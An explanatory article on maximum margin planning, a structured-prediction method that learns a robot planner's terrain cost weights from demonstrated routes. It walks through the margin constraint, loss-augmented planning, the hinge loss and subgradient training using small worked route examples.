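# Maximum margin planning and structured prediction methods for learning rewards from demonstrations

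## Why a robot's planning costs are learned from demonstrated plans

Maximum margin planning teaches a robot's route planner what to prefer and what to avoid from example routes instead of hand-set numbers. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced it for outdoor mobile robots in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). It belongs to imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to reproduce a task that a person demonstrates, and more narrowly to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a cost or reward function from observed behaviour. Its mathematics comes from text and image classification, where researchers had recently extended the support vector machine to predict whole sequences and trees.

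### Perception, cost map and planner

A mobile robot's software commonly has two parts, perception and a planner. Perception turns camera images and laser returns into a description of the surroundings, including where the ground lies, what stands above it, and the average colour and density of laser returns in each patch. The planner, an algorithm such as A* or Dijkstra's, takes a grid of costs, called the cost map, and finds the route with the lowest total cost. A cost function connects the two. It takes a patch's feature vector, which is the list of numbers perception has computed for that patch, and outputs a single number, the cost of crossing the patch.

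Researchers like this split because the planner supplies a long, coherent sequence of decisions, but robots no longer have to be built this way. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from such pipelines to single networks that map sensor input directly to actions.

A planner's cost function is hard to set by hand. Suppose a robot must reach a point on the far side of a thicket. The straight route crosses 6 cells of brush, and the detour crosses 10 cells of open grass. Let the cost of a cell be w₁ + w₂v, where v is the density of vegetation, 0 for grass and 1 for brush. The detour costs 10w₁ and the straight route 6w₁ + 6w₂, so the robot goes around whenever w₂ is more than two thirds of w₁. An engineer who wants the detour can easily satisfy that one inequality, but every other thicket, slope and ditch on the site adds another inequality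 on the same weights, and raising a weight to fix one route may spoil another a kilometre away.

Engineers dealt with this by trial and error. Ratliff and colleagues describe hand-designed rules with many parameters to tune at once, which people validated by watching the robot drive. In *Learning to Search*, a longer account of the method and its successors, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell call this procedure "guess-and-check". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Both could drive competently, but they did not believe they could specify the weights for these factors. This evidence is testimony from practitioners in two separate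 groups, without measurements of how long tuning took. It suggests learning the weights from demonstrated routes, because someone who cannot state the weights can still draw a route.

### Markov decision processes, features and visitation counts

The standard model for problems of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the robot might be), a set of actions, and for each state s and action a the probability p(s′ | s, a) of arriving in each possible next state s′. The Markov property is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each state-action pair also has a cost. Much of the literature uses rewards instead; a reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so minimising cost maximises reward. A policy assigns an action to each state, and solving the MDP means finding the policy with the lowest expected total cost.

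Path planning is the special case in which every action has one certain outcome. The MDP is then a directed graph, with states as nodes and actions as edges, and a plan is a path through it from start to goal. In their 2006 experiments, Ratliff and colleagues divided the terrain into a uniform grid, allowed moves from each cell to its eight neighbours, and searched the grid with A*.

A linear cost function multiplies each entry of the feature vector f(s, a) by a weight and sums the results: c(s, a) = wᵀf(s, a). To compute the cost of a whole plan, one counts how often it passes through each state-action pair and writes these visitation counts as a vector μ. For a path without loops, every entry of μ is 0 or 1. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the entries are expected counts. A vector μ can describe a possible plan only if departures from each state equal arrivals, except that the start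 has one extra departure and the goal has one extra arrival.

Let F be the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of all the state-action pairs. The product Fμ gives the total of each feature along the plan, and the plan's cost is wᵀFμ. A grid of 100 by 100 cells has nearly 80,000 state-action pairs, so μ is long, but Fμ has only as many entries as there are features. At the thicket, where the two features are distance and brush, the totals are (10, 0) for the detour and (6, 6) for the straight route. The terrain fixes F and the planner supplies μ, so the learner can change only w.

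### Copying actions, and why it falls short

A more direct way to use a demonstration is to skip costs and learn what the person did in each situation. The best-known early system of this kind was Pomerleau's ALVINN (1989), a neural network that predicted a steering angle from an image of the road ahead. The approach suits road following because the image contains most of the information the driver needs.

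Choosing actions from the features of the present state is harder when the goal is distant. Whether to pass a thicket on the left or the right may depend on a ravine 300 metres beyond it, and a function of those features can't account for the ravine unless somebody has encoded it in them. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues call such systems myopic because the features would have to summarise the long-term consequences of each action, and working those out is the job the engineer hoped to automate.

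Small errors also add up. If a classifier agrees with the demonstrator on 99% of steps and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 13% chance of reproducing a 200-step route without a mistake. A mistake puts the robot somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the training examples give little guidance and another mistake is more likely. This mismatch between training and deployment is called covariate shift, and Gammelli and colleagues still list it among the main obstacles to trusting copied policies in the field. One remedy, the DAgger algorithm of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrains on the answers. This addresses covariate shift but takes more of the expert's time, and it does not solve the problem of the ravine.

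Learning costs leaves the long-range reasoning to the planner. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A method that copies the expert's actions may learn to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never visited. A method that instead learns what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, can plan through streets that appear in no demonstration.

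### Many costs explain the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inferring rewards in general MDPs. They identified degeneracy as a key issue, because a large set of reward functions makes any given behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward function that is zero everywhere. If every action has zero cost, all plans tie, so the demonstration is optimal even though the learner has learned nothing from it.

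Ruling out zero does not help much, because weights that fit the same demonstration perfectly can still produce opposite behaviour at the next obstacle. The demonstrated detour around the thicket shows only that w₂ is at least two thirds of w₁, so the weights (1, 1) and (1, 50) both fit. At a second thicket, the way through is again 6 cells but the way around is 20. Under (1, 1), the straight route costs 12 and the detour 20, so the robot goes through the brush. Under (1, 50), the straight route costs 306, so the robot goes around.

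More demonstrations narrow the range of possible rewards, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, an observation they trace to a 1998 paper by Russell. For instance, multiplying every cost by ten never changes which path has the lowest cost. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) therefore advise against judging a method by how close its learned rewards are to the true ones, and prefer to compare how well the resulting behaviour scores.

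Abbeel and Ng avoided the ambiguity with a method that doesn't need the true weights. If the real cost is linear in known features, any policy with the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator's also has the same expected cost, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm therefore searches for a policy whose totals match.

This works in theory and in simulation, but Ratliff and colleagues doubt that it suits real robots. A human driver is not acting inside the robot's simplified model and is rarely optimal, so there is almost never an optimal policy with exactly the demonstrated totals. The algorithm therefore uses a random mixture of policies. Infinitely many mixtures match the totals, and some behave very differently from others. Maximum entropy IRL, a probabilistic method published in 2008, selects one of them. When the cost is a nonlinear function of the features, equal totals also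 no longer imply equal cost.

Ng and Russell had suggested another solution, a natural heuristic that prefers, among all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy from other policies as widely as possible. Classification already had a well-developed theory for the same preference.

### The support vector machine

A support vector machine sorts points into two classes. Each training point is a vector xᵢ with a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and training finds weights w for which wᵀxᵢ is positive when yᵢ = +1 and negative when yᵢ = −1. The usual version adds a constant offset, which doesn't affect the explanation here. The points where wᵀx = 0 form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general.

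If one boundary separates the classes, usually infinitely many do. The support vector machine uses the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. Doubling w doubles every score without moving the boundary, so the scale of w is fixed by convention, by requiring yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every point. The points nearest the best boundary then lie at distance 1/‖w‖ from it, so the shortest w that meets all the requirements gives the widest margin.

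Real data seldom separate cleanly, so each point gets a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which it may miss its requirement. The full problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

A point beyond its margin has zero slack. A point on the correct side of the boundary but inside the margin has slack between 0 and 1, and a misclassified point has slack above 1. The constant C sets how much weight reducing slack gets relative to widening the margin.

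Requiring every training point to score at least 1 rules out the degenerate answer w = 0 when there is no slack, because zero weights give every point a score of zero. With slack, zero weights are allowed but incur a penalty of C for every training point, so any w that separates the data reasonably well gives a lower objective unless C is very small. The requirement also fixes the scale of w, which would otherwise be arbitrary. Abbeel and Ng had noticed that the step of their algorithm that guesses a reward is a support vector machine problem, with the expert's feature totals labelled +1 and those of the policies found so far labelled −1.

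### A path as a class

Choosing a route requires more than two classes. The extension to many classes gives each candidate answer y for an input x the score wᵀf(x, y), where f now describes the input and the answer together, and predicts the answer with the highest score. *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues, 2005) defines the margin as the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. Slack works as before.

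Structured prediction applies this to answers made of many interdependent parts. In *Max-Margin Markov Networks*, Taskar, Guestrin and Koller worked with about 6,100 handwritten words averaging eight letters. An eight-letter word has 26⁸ possible readings, roughly 209 billion, and each is a class. Classifying each letter separately avoids having so many classes but ignores what each letter reveals about its neighbours.

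Taskar and colleagues treated the whole word as the answer and scored it as a sum of terms, each involving only two adjacent letters. Dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by reusing the solutions of its shorter tails, can then find the best reading without listing them all. They also made the required margin grow with the number of wrong letters, so the correct reading must outscore a reading with six errors by more than it outscores a reading with one. They report large gains in accuracy over letter-by-letter support vector machines and probabilistic sequence models.

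The training optimisation has one constraint for every wrong answer to every example, so it can be too large to solve directly. Taskar and colleagues showed that when scores and errors both break down into local terms, the problem can be rewritten as an equivalent one of manageable size. Tsochantaridis and colleagues kept the full problem but proved that, for a large range of structures, an algorithm can get as close as desired to the optimum in polynomial time while examining only a small subset of the constraints.

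Paths can be treated the same way. The input is a map with its features, a start and a goal. Each path between the start and the goal is a class, and its score is its cost with the sign reversed. The number of classes grows as fast as it does for words. In an exercise by Gammelli and colleagues, a traveller can move in only two directions on a grid with three segments to a side. The grid has 20 routes, and dynamic programming needs 15 evaluations. With 50 segments to a side, there are about 10²⁹ routes, and dynamic programming needs 2,600 evaluations.

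Deciding separately whether each cell lies on the best path would be like reading a word one letter at a time, and would work less well, because the chosen cells might not connect. A planner produces only connected paths, so Ratliff and colleagues could use the robot's own planner to search the wrong paths during training and require the demonstrated path to beat all of them by a margin.

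## Maximum margin planning: the demonstrated plan must win by a margin

Maximum margin planning starts from a set of solved planning problems. Each consists of a map with its features, a start and a goal, and a route that a person drew or drove between them. The maps may show different places, but the method learns a single weight vector w for all of them.

A small example is enough to follow the whole derivation. Suppose there are only three routes from start to goal:

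| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Route B shares 2 road cells with A and crosses 2 grass cells. If a road cell costs r and a grass cell costs g, routes A, B and C cost 6r, 2r + 2g and 3g. With both weights at 1, the costs are 6, 4 and 3, so the planner returns C.

The last column is computed from a loss field, which gives each state and action a non-negative penalty for departing from the demonstration. The simplest is the Hamming field, which is 0 along the demonstrated route and 1 everywhere else. If l is the loss field written as a vector, a plan with visitation counts μ has a total loss of lᵀμ. In this example, lᵀμ is the number of cells the plan visits off route A.

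### The margin constraint

Let μᵢ be the demonstration on map i, and let Gᵢ be the set of all plans from its start to its goal. Ratliff and colleagues look for weights such that every plan μ in Gᵢ satisfies

wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ.

The demonstration's cost must be at most the other plan's cost minus that plan's loss. A near copy of the demonstration may cost almost the same, but a plan that strays for most of its length must cost much more. In the example, B has to cost at least 2 more than A, and C at least 3 more:

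- For B, 6r ≤ 2r + 2g − 2.
- For C, 6r ≤ 3g − 3.

Both constraints reduce to g ≥ 2r + 1. Without the losses, they would reduce to g ≥ 2r, which allows all three routes to tie at g = 2r.

The demonstration is also in Gᵢ, but its loss is zero, so its constraint always holds. If Gᵢ contained only one other plan, with a loss of 1, that plan's constraint would be wᵀx ≥ 1, where x is the plan's feature totals minus the demonstration's. An ordinary support vector machine imposes the same constraint.

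Taskar and colleagues introduced the margin that grows with the loss. Their loss counted wrong letters, whereas a planner's counts wrong cells. A simpler rule would require the same margin over every wrong answer. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007), in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, compared the two rules on the same handwritten words, along with a perceptron, which requires no margin. In each round they trained on 600 examples and tested on 5,500. The growing margin generalised noticeably better than the other two methods. The fixed margin came second, and the perceptron, which overfitted quickly, came last. The comparison covers only one data set, made up of letters, but there is also a theoretical reason to expect something similar for routes. With a fixed margin, the bound that Ratliff and colleagues prove on a planner's accumulated loss would be much weaker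 and would grow with the size of the map.

### One planning problem in place of all the constraints

There is one constraint for every possible plan, and a modest grid can have 10²⁹ of them. For a given map, though, the left side is the same in every constraint. If the inequality holds for the plan with the lowest right side, it holds for all of them. The learner therefore needs only that one plan:

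μᵢ* = the plan in Gᵢ that minimises (wᵀFᵢ − lᵢᵀ)μ.

The cost map is wᵀFᵢ, and wᵀFᵢ − lᵢᵀ is the same map with the loss field subtracted cell by cell. Finding μᵢ* on this altered map is called loss-augmented planning. It is an ordinary planning problem that the robot's existing planner can solve. Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues write in *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)* that the framework applies to any planner that minimises a cost over paths. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) states the same method in terms of rewards, so it adds the margin instead of subtracting it, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm to find the best route under the altered rewards.

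At weights (1, 1), subtracting the loss lowers each grass cell from 1 to 0 and leaves the cells of route A unchanged. The augmented costs are 6, 2 and 0, so the planner returns C, as it did on the original map. At weights (1, 2.5), the plain costs are 6, 7 and 7.5, so the demonstration is already the cheapest route. But the augmented costs are 6, 5 and 4.5, so the planner still returns C on the augmented map. Training continues because the demonstration doesn't yet win by the required margin.

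In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues describe this as a handicap during training. The loss field lowers the cost of places off the demonstrated path. If the demonstrated path still has the lowest total cost, the cost function has some room for error on new maps. After training, the robot plans on the plain cost map, without the loss field.

A* needs strictly positive costs, but subtracting a loss can push a cell's cost to zero or below. Ratliff and colleagues keep every cost on the training maps above a fixed positive constant. If that constant is at least as large as the largest penalty in the loss field, the augmented costs stay positive too.

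### Why the weights must be small

The margin constraint is not enough by itself, because multiplying w by a constant also multiplies every cost difference. With weights (1, 2.1), the routes cost 6, 6.2 and 6.3, so the demonstration wins by only 0.2 and 0.3 instead of the required 2 and 3. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the costs to 60, 62 and 63, which meet both constraints exactly, but the planner behaves the same way. Any weights that put the demonstration even slightly ahead could be scaled up to meet any margin, so the margin alone would not rule any of them out.

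Ratliff and colleagues therefore look for the smallest weight vector that meets the constraints. The weights (10, 21) and (1, 3) both do, but the second vector is much shorter. It also weights grass three times as heavily as road, compared with 2.1 times for the first. When w has to stay short, the learner can widen the gap only by changing the ratios between the weights, and those ratios determine the route. Zero weights, which would explain any behaviour, fail because the constraint for route B would become 0 ≤ −2.

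Small weights can still be unusable. The shortest vector with g ≥ 2r + 1 is (−0.4, 0.2), which gives road a negative cost, so on a map with loops a planner could keep lowering its total cost by driving in circles. The lower limit on costs prevents this. If every cell must cost at least 1, the shortest vector that meets the constraint is (1, 3).

### Slack

People's routes wander and contradict one another, so there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint. Each demonstration therefore gets a slack variable ξᵢ, the amount by which it may miss its margin. With N demonstrations, the problem is to minimise

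(1/N) Σᵢ ξᵢ + (λ/2)‖w‖²

subject, for each i, to

wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ min {wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ} + ξᵢ,

where the minimum is over all plans μ in Gᵢ. The constant λ sets how much short weights count against missed margins. A single slack variable covers all the competitors of one demonstration, so only the worst violation counts.

Gammelli and colleagues see slack as the method's main advantage over Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If the expert is suboptimal, there may be no weights under which the expert beats every alternative. The earlier algorithm may then return zero weights and a zero margin. Slack lets the learner accept some violations and still find informative weights.

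The 2006 formulation can also square the slack, which penalises a large violation more than several small ones. It can give each demonstration its own multiplier, which can stop long routes from counting for more than short ones just because their costs are summed over more cells.

### The structured hinge loss

The slack variables can now be eliminated. Since the demonstration is one of the plans in Gᵢ, the minimum in the constraint can never exceed the demonstration's own cost, so ξᵢ is never negative. The objective also pushes ξᵢ down as far as the constraint permits. At the optimum it therefore equals the violation exactly:

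ξᵢ = wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min {wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ}.

Putting this expression into the objective leaves a function of w alone:

R(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ (wᵀFᵢμᵢ − min {wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ}) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The part in brackets is the structured hinge loss, which is the demonstration's cost minus the lowest loss-augmented cost of any plan. At weights (1, 1) it is 6 − 0 = 6. The next table keeps the cost of road at 1 and raises the cost of grass. The planning loss is the loss of the route that the planner returns on the cost map without the loss augmentation.

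| Grass cost | Costs of A, B, C | Planner returns | Planning loss | Augmented costs | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4, 3 | C | 3 | 6, 2, 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6 | any of the three | 0, 2 or 3 | 6, 4, 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 6, 7, 7.5 | A | 0 | 6, 5, 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 6, 8, 9 | A | 0 | 6, 6, 6 | 0 |

We want to minimise the planning loss, but a small change to the weights usually leaves the route and therefore the loss unchanged, so a learning algorithm can't use it to tell which way to move the weights. The planning loss stays at 3 while the grass cost rises from 1 towards 2, then drops straight to 0. The hinge loss falls by 3 for every unit added to the grass cost, until it reaches zero at a grass cost of 3.

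Lowering the hinge loss helps because it is never smaller than the planning loss. To see why, let μ̂ be the plan that the planner returns on the plain cost map. The minimum in the hinge loss is over all plans, including μ̂, so

hinge loss ≥ wᵀFᵢμᵢ − (wᵀFᵢμ̂ − lᵢᵀμ̂) = (wᵀFᵢμᵢ − wᵀFᵢμ̂) + lᵢᵀμ̂.

The difference in brackets cannot be negative, because the demonstration's cost is at least that of μ̂, the minimum-cost plan. The remaining term, lᵢᵀμ̂, is the planning loss, so a hinge loss of zero guarantees a planning loss of zero.

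The hinge loss is also convex in w, so a learning algorithm can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. For any fixed plan μ, wᵀFᵢμ − lᵢᵀμ is linear in w apart from a constant. The minimum of these functions over plans is concave, and subtracting it from the linear term wᵀFᵢμᵢ gives a convex function. The squared length of w is also convex, so the whole objective is convex. The proof of the upper bound doesn't assume that costs are linear in the features, so the bound also holds for a boosted or neural cost function, but convexity in the parameters does depend on that assumption.

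The bound can be very loose. At weights (10, 10) the planner returns C, as it does at (1, 1), so the planning loss is still 3. But the hinge loss rises from 6 to 33, because the demonstration now costs 60 and C's augmented cost is 27. A demonstration that no weights can make optimal may therefore add far more to the objective than its planning loss. Minimising the bound also does not always minimise the planning loss, even with unlimited data. This problem matters most when demonstrators disagree.

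The result also depends on λ. With the road cost fixed at 1, the objective in the example is 9 − 3g + (λ/2)(1 + g²) for grass costs g up to 3. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at g = 3, where the demonstration wins by the full margin. At λ = 2, the minimum is at g = 1.5, and the planner takes route C again.

### The quadratic program and its size

Ratliff and colleagues also put the problem into a form that standard optimisation software accepts. The difficulty is the minimum inside each constraint, and linear programming duality offers a way to remove it. Give every state x a number v(x), with v = 0 at the goal, and require for every state and action that

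v(x) ≤ c̃(x, a) + Σ p(x′ | x, a) v(x′),

where c̃ is the loss-augmented cost and the sum is over the possible next states x′. For a path planner, this means that v at one cell is at most the augmented cost of a step plus v at the next cell. Adding up these inequalities along a route shows that v at the start is at most the route's total augmented cost. This is true of every route, so v at the start cannot exceed the lowest augmented cost, and the largest value that the inequalities permit is equal to it.

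The constraint on the demonstration then becomes wᵀFᵢμᵢ ≤ v(start) + ξᵢ. All the constraints are now linear in the unknowns w, v and ξ, and the objective is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program. The number of constraints now grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs and demonstrations, rather than exponentially.

That is compact compared with 10²⁹ constraints, but still large. A 100 by 100 grid adds nearly 80,000 constraints and 10,000 unknowns for each demonstration, and a 1,000 by 1,000 grid adds nearly 8 million constraints and a million unknowns. Solving the program is at least as hard as solving a single MDP by linear programming, which is often much slower than using a specialised planner such as A*. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, judge a direct solution intractable in practice for this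 reason. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, they report that their own method often quickly solves path problems that a generic solver could not represent. That method keeps the hinge form and minimises it by running the planner repeatedly and correcting the weights after each run.

### Choosing the loss field

A planner adds up costs cell by cell, so the loss must also be a sum over cells. Otherwise it can't be subtracted from the cost map. This rules out a loss equal to the plan's greatest distance from the demonstration, and also a loss of 1 for every route except the demonstrated one, because in both cases the amount that one cell adds depends on the rest of the route.

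The same requirement explains why maximum margin planning uses the loss to scale the margin rather than the slack. Tsochantaridis and colleagues describe the alternative, which fixes the margin and scales the slack with the loss. Finding the worst violation then means maximising the plan's loss times the amount by which it misses the margin. Each factor is a sum over cells, but their product is not, so an ordinary planner cannot maximise it.

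In a general MDP, Ratliff and colleagues suggest an additive loss that penalises either acting differently from the teacher in states the teacher visits or entering states the teacher avoids. They also use the loss field to add prior knowledge. An engineer who knows that certain places are dangerous can give them a high loss, and the learner must then score the demonstration better than routes through them by a large margin.

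For paths, they found that a smoothed version of the Hamming field worked somewhat better. It rises gradually from 0 on the demonstration to 1 some distance away, so a route that runs close to the demonstration has only a small loss. Ratliff and colleagues usually used the smoothed version in later work, and said it helps when demonstrations are noisy.

An invented example shows how much the smoothing can matter. Suppose a person drives 50 cells along a road that is two cells wide, and a shortcut of 20 cells crosses the grass. A third route follows the other lane of the road. It has the same features as the demonstration, so the two routes cost the same under any weights. Its loss under the Hamming field is 50 because every cell is off the demonstrated path, so the hinge loss can never fall below 50. The shortcut has a loss of only 20, so weights of (1, 1) reach that floor: 50 − (20 − 20)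 = 50. At these weights the shortcut costs 30 less than the road, but the hinge loss can't be improved. Zero weights reach the same floor, and they are the solution because they have the smallest norm.

If a smoothed field puts a loss of 0.1 on the neighbouring lane, the floor falls to 5. With the shortcut's loss still at 20 and the road cost at 1, the hinge loss reaches this floor only when the shortcut costs 65, or 3.25 per cell of grass. The planner then keeps to the road. Real maps have many more routes, and their features are seldom exactly equal. But roads several cells wide are common, and a person rarely has a reason to prefer one line of cells over the next.

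### Imitation without an assumed reward

The derivation does not require the person who demonstrated route A to have been minimising a cost. Ratliff and colleagues regard this as a basic difference from inverse reinforcement learning by feature matching. They compare it to the difference between generative learning, which models how the data came about, and discriminative learning, which learns only to produce the right output. Feature matching, they argue, assumes that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally in the MDP and that the learner can nearly match the demonstrated feature totals. Maximum margin planning aims only to reproduce the behaviour, and in their words it is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". It uses the MDP to make the output a connected route and to supply a set of candidate behaviours.

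This suits human demonstrators, who are rarely optimal in the robot's simplified model, but bad demonstrations can still harm learning. The learner can produce only routes that are optimal under some available cost function. A demonstration outside that set has a positive hinge loss whatever the weights, and it can pull the weights away from values that would suit the other demonstrations.

A drawback is that the learned weights do not estimate anyone's preferences. Suppose the person in the example assigns a cost of 1 to each road cell and 2.1 to each grass cell. Route A is then optimal, with a total cost of 6 against 6.2 and 6.3 for the alternatives. Yet these weights have a hinge loss of 2.7, while (1, 3) has none, so with a small λ and a minimum cost of 1 per cell, training returns (1, 3). If an engineer raises the loss on grass from 1 to 5 per cell, the constraint becomes g ≥ 2r + 5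 and training returns (1, 7). The learned ratio of grass cost to road cost rises from 3 to 7 because of the engineer's choice of loss, even though the demonstration is the same.

As at the second thicket, the difference can change the planned route. Suppose a shortcut replaces 20 cells of road, with a total cost of 20, with 4 cells of grass. The shortcut's cost is 12 at weights (1, 3) and 28 at (1, 7), so the first planner takes it, which is also the best choice under the true weights, and the second stays on the road.

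Later authors nevertheless classify the method as inverse reinforcement learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) presents it as a way to obtain a unique solution to that problem. The objective does have a single minimum when λ is above zero, but its location depends partly on the loss field and the preference for small weights. This is acceptable for making a robot follow roads, because the routes can be checked directly, but you can't infer from the weights how strongly a driver dislikes grass. It also isn't safe to use the weights with a different planner, since Ratliff and colleagues describe the goal as finding the proper cost function for a specific one.

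How serious a flaw this is depends on the alternatives, none of which can recover the true reward from routes alone. With a probabilistic model of the demonstrator, the weights are at least estimates under an explicit assumption, and data can provide evidence against that assumption. The hinge loss measures only how far the demonstrations are from winning by the margins the engineer chose.

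## Training by repeated planning: the subgradient method and the 2006 route tests

The structured hinge loss is convex, but it has corners where the gradient doesn't exist. For one demonstration it is the largest of many linear functions of the weights, one for each plan. With a road cost of r and a grass cost of g, the functions for the three-route example are:

- Route A: 0
- Route B: 4r − 2g + 2
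- Route C: 6r − 3g + 3

The coefficients are the demonstration's feature totals minus the other plan's, and the constant is the other plan's loss. At weights (1, 1) the three values are 0, 4 and 6, so the hinge loss is 6, which is route C's value. The hinge loss has a corner wherever two plans tie for the largest value.

At such points, a subgradient can be used in place of the gradient. For a convex function h, a vector u is a subgradient at w if h(w′) ≥ h(w) + uᵀ(w′ − w) for every w′. This means that a flat surface with slope u touches h at w and never rises above it. Any linear function that attains the maximum at w has this property, so its slope is a subgradient. To find a subgradient, the learner needs only the plan with the largest value, which loss-augmented planning returns. If several plans tie, any of them will do.

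### One round of training

In each round, the learner runs the planner on every loss-augmented training map and gets a plan μᵢ* for each. It totals the features along the demonstration and along μᵢ*, subtracts one total from the other, and changes the weights:

w ← P[w − α((1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*) + λw)].

α is the step size, and P moves the weights back into the permitted set if the step takes them outside it. The step lowers the cost of features that occur more in the demonstration than in the planner's route, and raises the cost of those that occur less. Cells that both routes cross cancel out in the update.

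The example uses a step size of 0.1, sets λ to zero, and requires every cell to cost at least 0.1. At (1, 1) the augmented planner returns C, so the subgradient is (6, 0) − (0, 3) = (6, −3). The step lowers the road cost by 0.6 and raises the grass cost by 0.3.

| Steps taken | Weights (road, grass) | Costs of A, B, C | Augmented costs | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 6, 4, 3 | 6, 2, 0 | 6 |
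| 1 | (0.4, 1.3) | 2.4, 3.4, 3.9 | 2.4, 1.4, 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.1, 1.6) | 0.6, 3.4, 4.8 | 0.6, 1.4, 1.8 | 0 |

After one step, the ordinary planner picks A, but the augmented planner still picks C, so the subgradient is (6, −3) again. The second step leads to (−0.2, 1.6), where the negative road cost would reward the robot for driving on roads. Projection raises the road cost to 0.1, and at (0.1, 1.6) the demonstration costs less than each alternative by at least the required margin.

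### Keeping costs positive

If a cell with features f costs less than the minimum ε, the nearest weights that raise its cost to ε are w + ((ε − wᵀf)/‖f‖²)f. For a road cell, f is (1, 0), so the correction adds 0.3 to the road weight and leaves the grass weight unchanged. A real map has thousands of such constraints, and correcting one may violate another. Ratliff and colleagues therefore repeatedly find and correct the most violated constraint. The result only has to be at least as close as before to every permitted weight vector, so it need not be the exact nearest point.

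Engineers can add other requirements in the same way, for example that one kind of terrain must cost at least twice as much as another. They can also pull the weights towards a prior estimate instead of towards zero.

However, the projection applies only to the training maps, so a cell with an unusual combination of features on a new map can still get a negative cost. Later versions of the method avoid this by exponentiating the costs.

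### Step sizes and convergence

The subgradient method can make the objective worse from one round to the next. Suppose training in the example continues from (0.1, 1.6) with λ = 0.1. Every margin is met, so only the λw term acts, and it shrinks the grass cost by 1% a round. After 29 rounds the grass cost is just below 1.2, the margin over C is no longer met, and the next step adds 0.3 to it. That step raises the objective from about 0.09 to 0.11. The best weights are (0.1, 1.2), but with a constant step the grass cost repeatedly falls to about 1.2 and jumps back to about 1.5.

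Ordinary gradient descent can use a line search to choose each step so that the objective falls. Ratliff and colleagues point out in their 2007 paper that when the objective has corners, a line search can get stuck at a point that isn't the minimum, so they fix the step sizes in advance.

*Maximum Margin Planning* gives a guarantee for a constant step α of at most 1/λ. If no subgradient near the optimum is longer than C, then after t rounds

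‖wₜ − w_min‖² ≤ (1 − αλ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w_min‖² + αC²/λ,

where w_min minimises the objective. The first term shrinks by a constant factor each round, which is called linear convergence. The second term doesn't shrink, so the guarantee covers only a region of radius √(αC²/λ) around the optimum. It also requires λ to be positive, which excludes the unregularised steps in the table.

The region can be too large to be informative. In the example, C is about 6.7 and α equals λ, so the radius is also about 6.7, but the weights stay within 0.4 of the optimum. Halving the radius requires a step size one quarter as large, and the first term then needs about four times as many rounds to shrink by the same amount.

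Steps that shrink as 1/t converge to the minimum, but at a slower than linear rate. In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues often used steps proportional to 1/(t + m) or 1/√(t + m), where a larger m makes the early steps shrink more gradually.

Speed in practice depends mostly on the planner, or on whatever algorithm replaces it. On the handwritten words, the 2007 program finished ten rounds of training and testing in 17 seconds, with an error of 0.20, statistically the same as the error Taskar and colleagues had reported. On the harder task of labeling laser points as buildings, trees or shrubs, the subgradient method took about 65 minutes to beat the best objective value that a commercial quadratic programming solver had reached in the same time. A variant that also uses past subgradients to rescale the steps needed 15 minutes. The solver's memory use had limited the training set to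 about 30,000 of 20 million points, whereas the subgradient method's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of points.

### Learning from one route after another

The same update works when routes arrive one at a time. The robot gets a map, plans with its current weights, sees the route it should have taken, and takes a step. Ratliff and colleagues bound the total planning loss over n such rounds. If some weight vector w* meets every margin on every map, and λ is set to √(1 + ln n)/(‖w*‖√n), the bound is

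total planning loss ≤ ‖w*‖ √(n(1 + ln n)).

The total loss may keep growing, but the average loss per route goes to zero. If ‖w*‖ is 10, the bound limits the average loss to 2.4 cells over 100 routes and 0.32 over 10,000.

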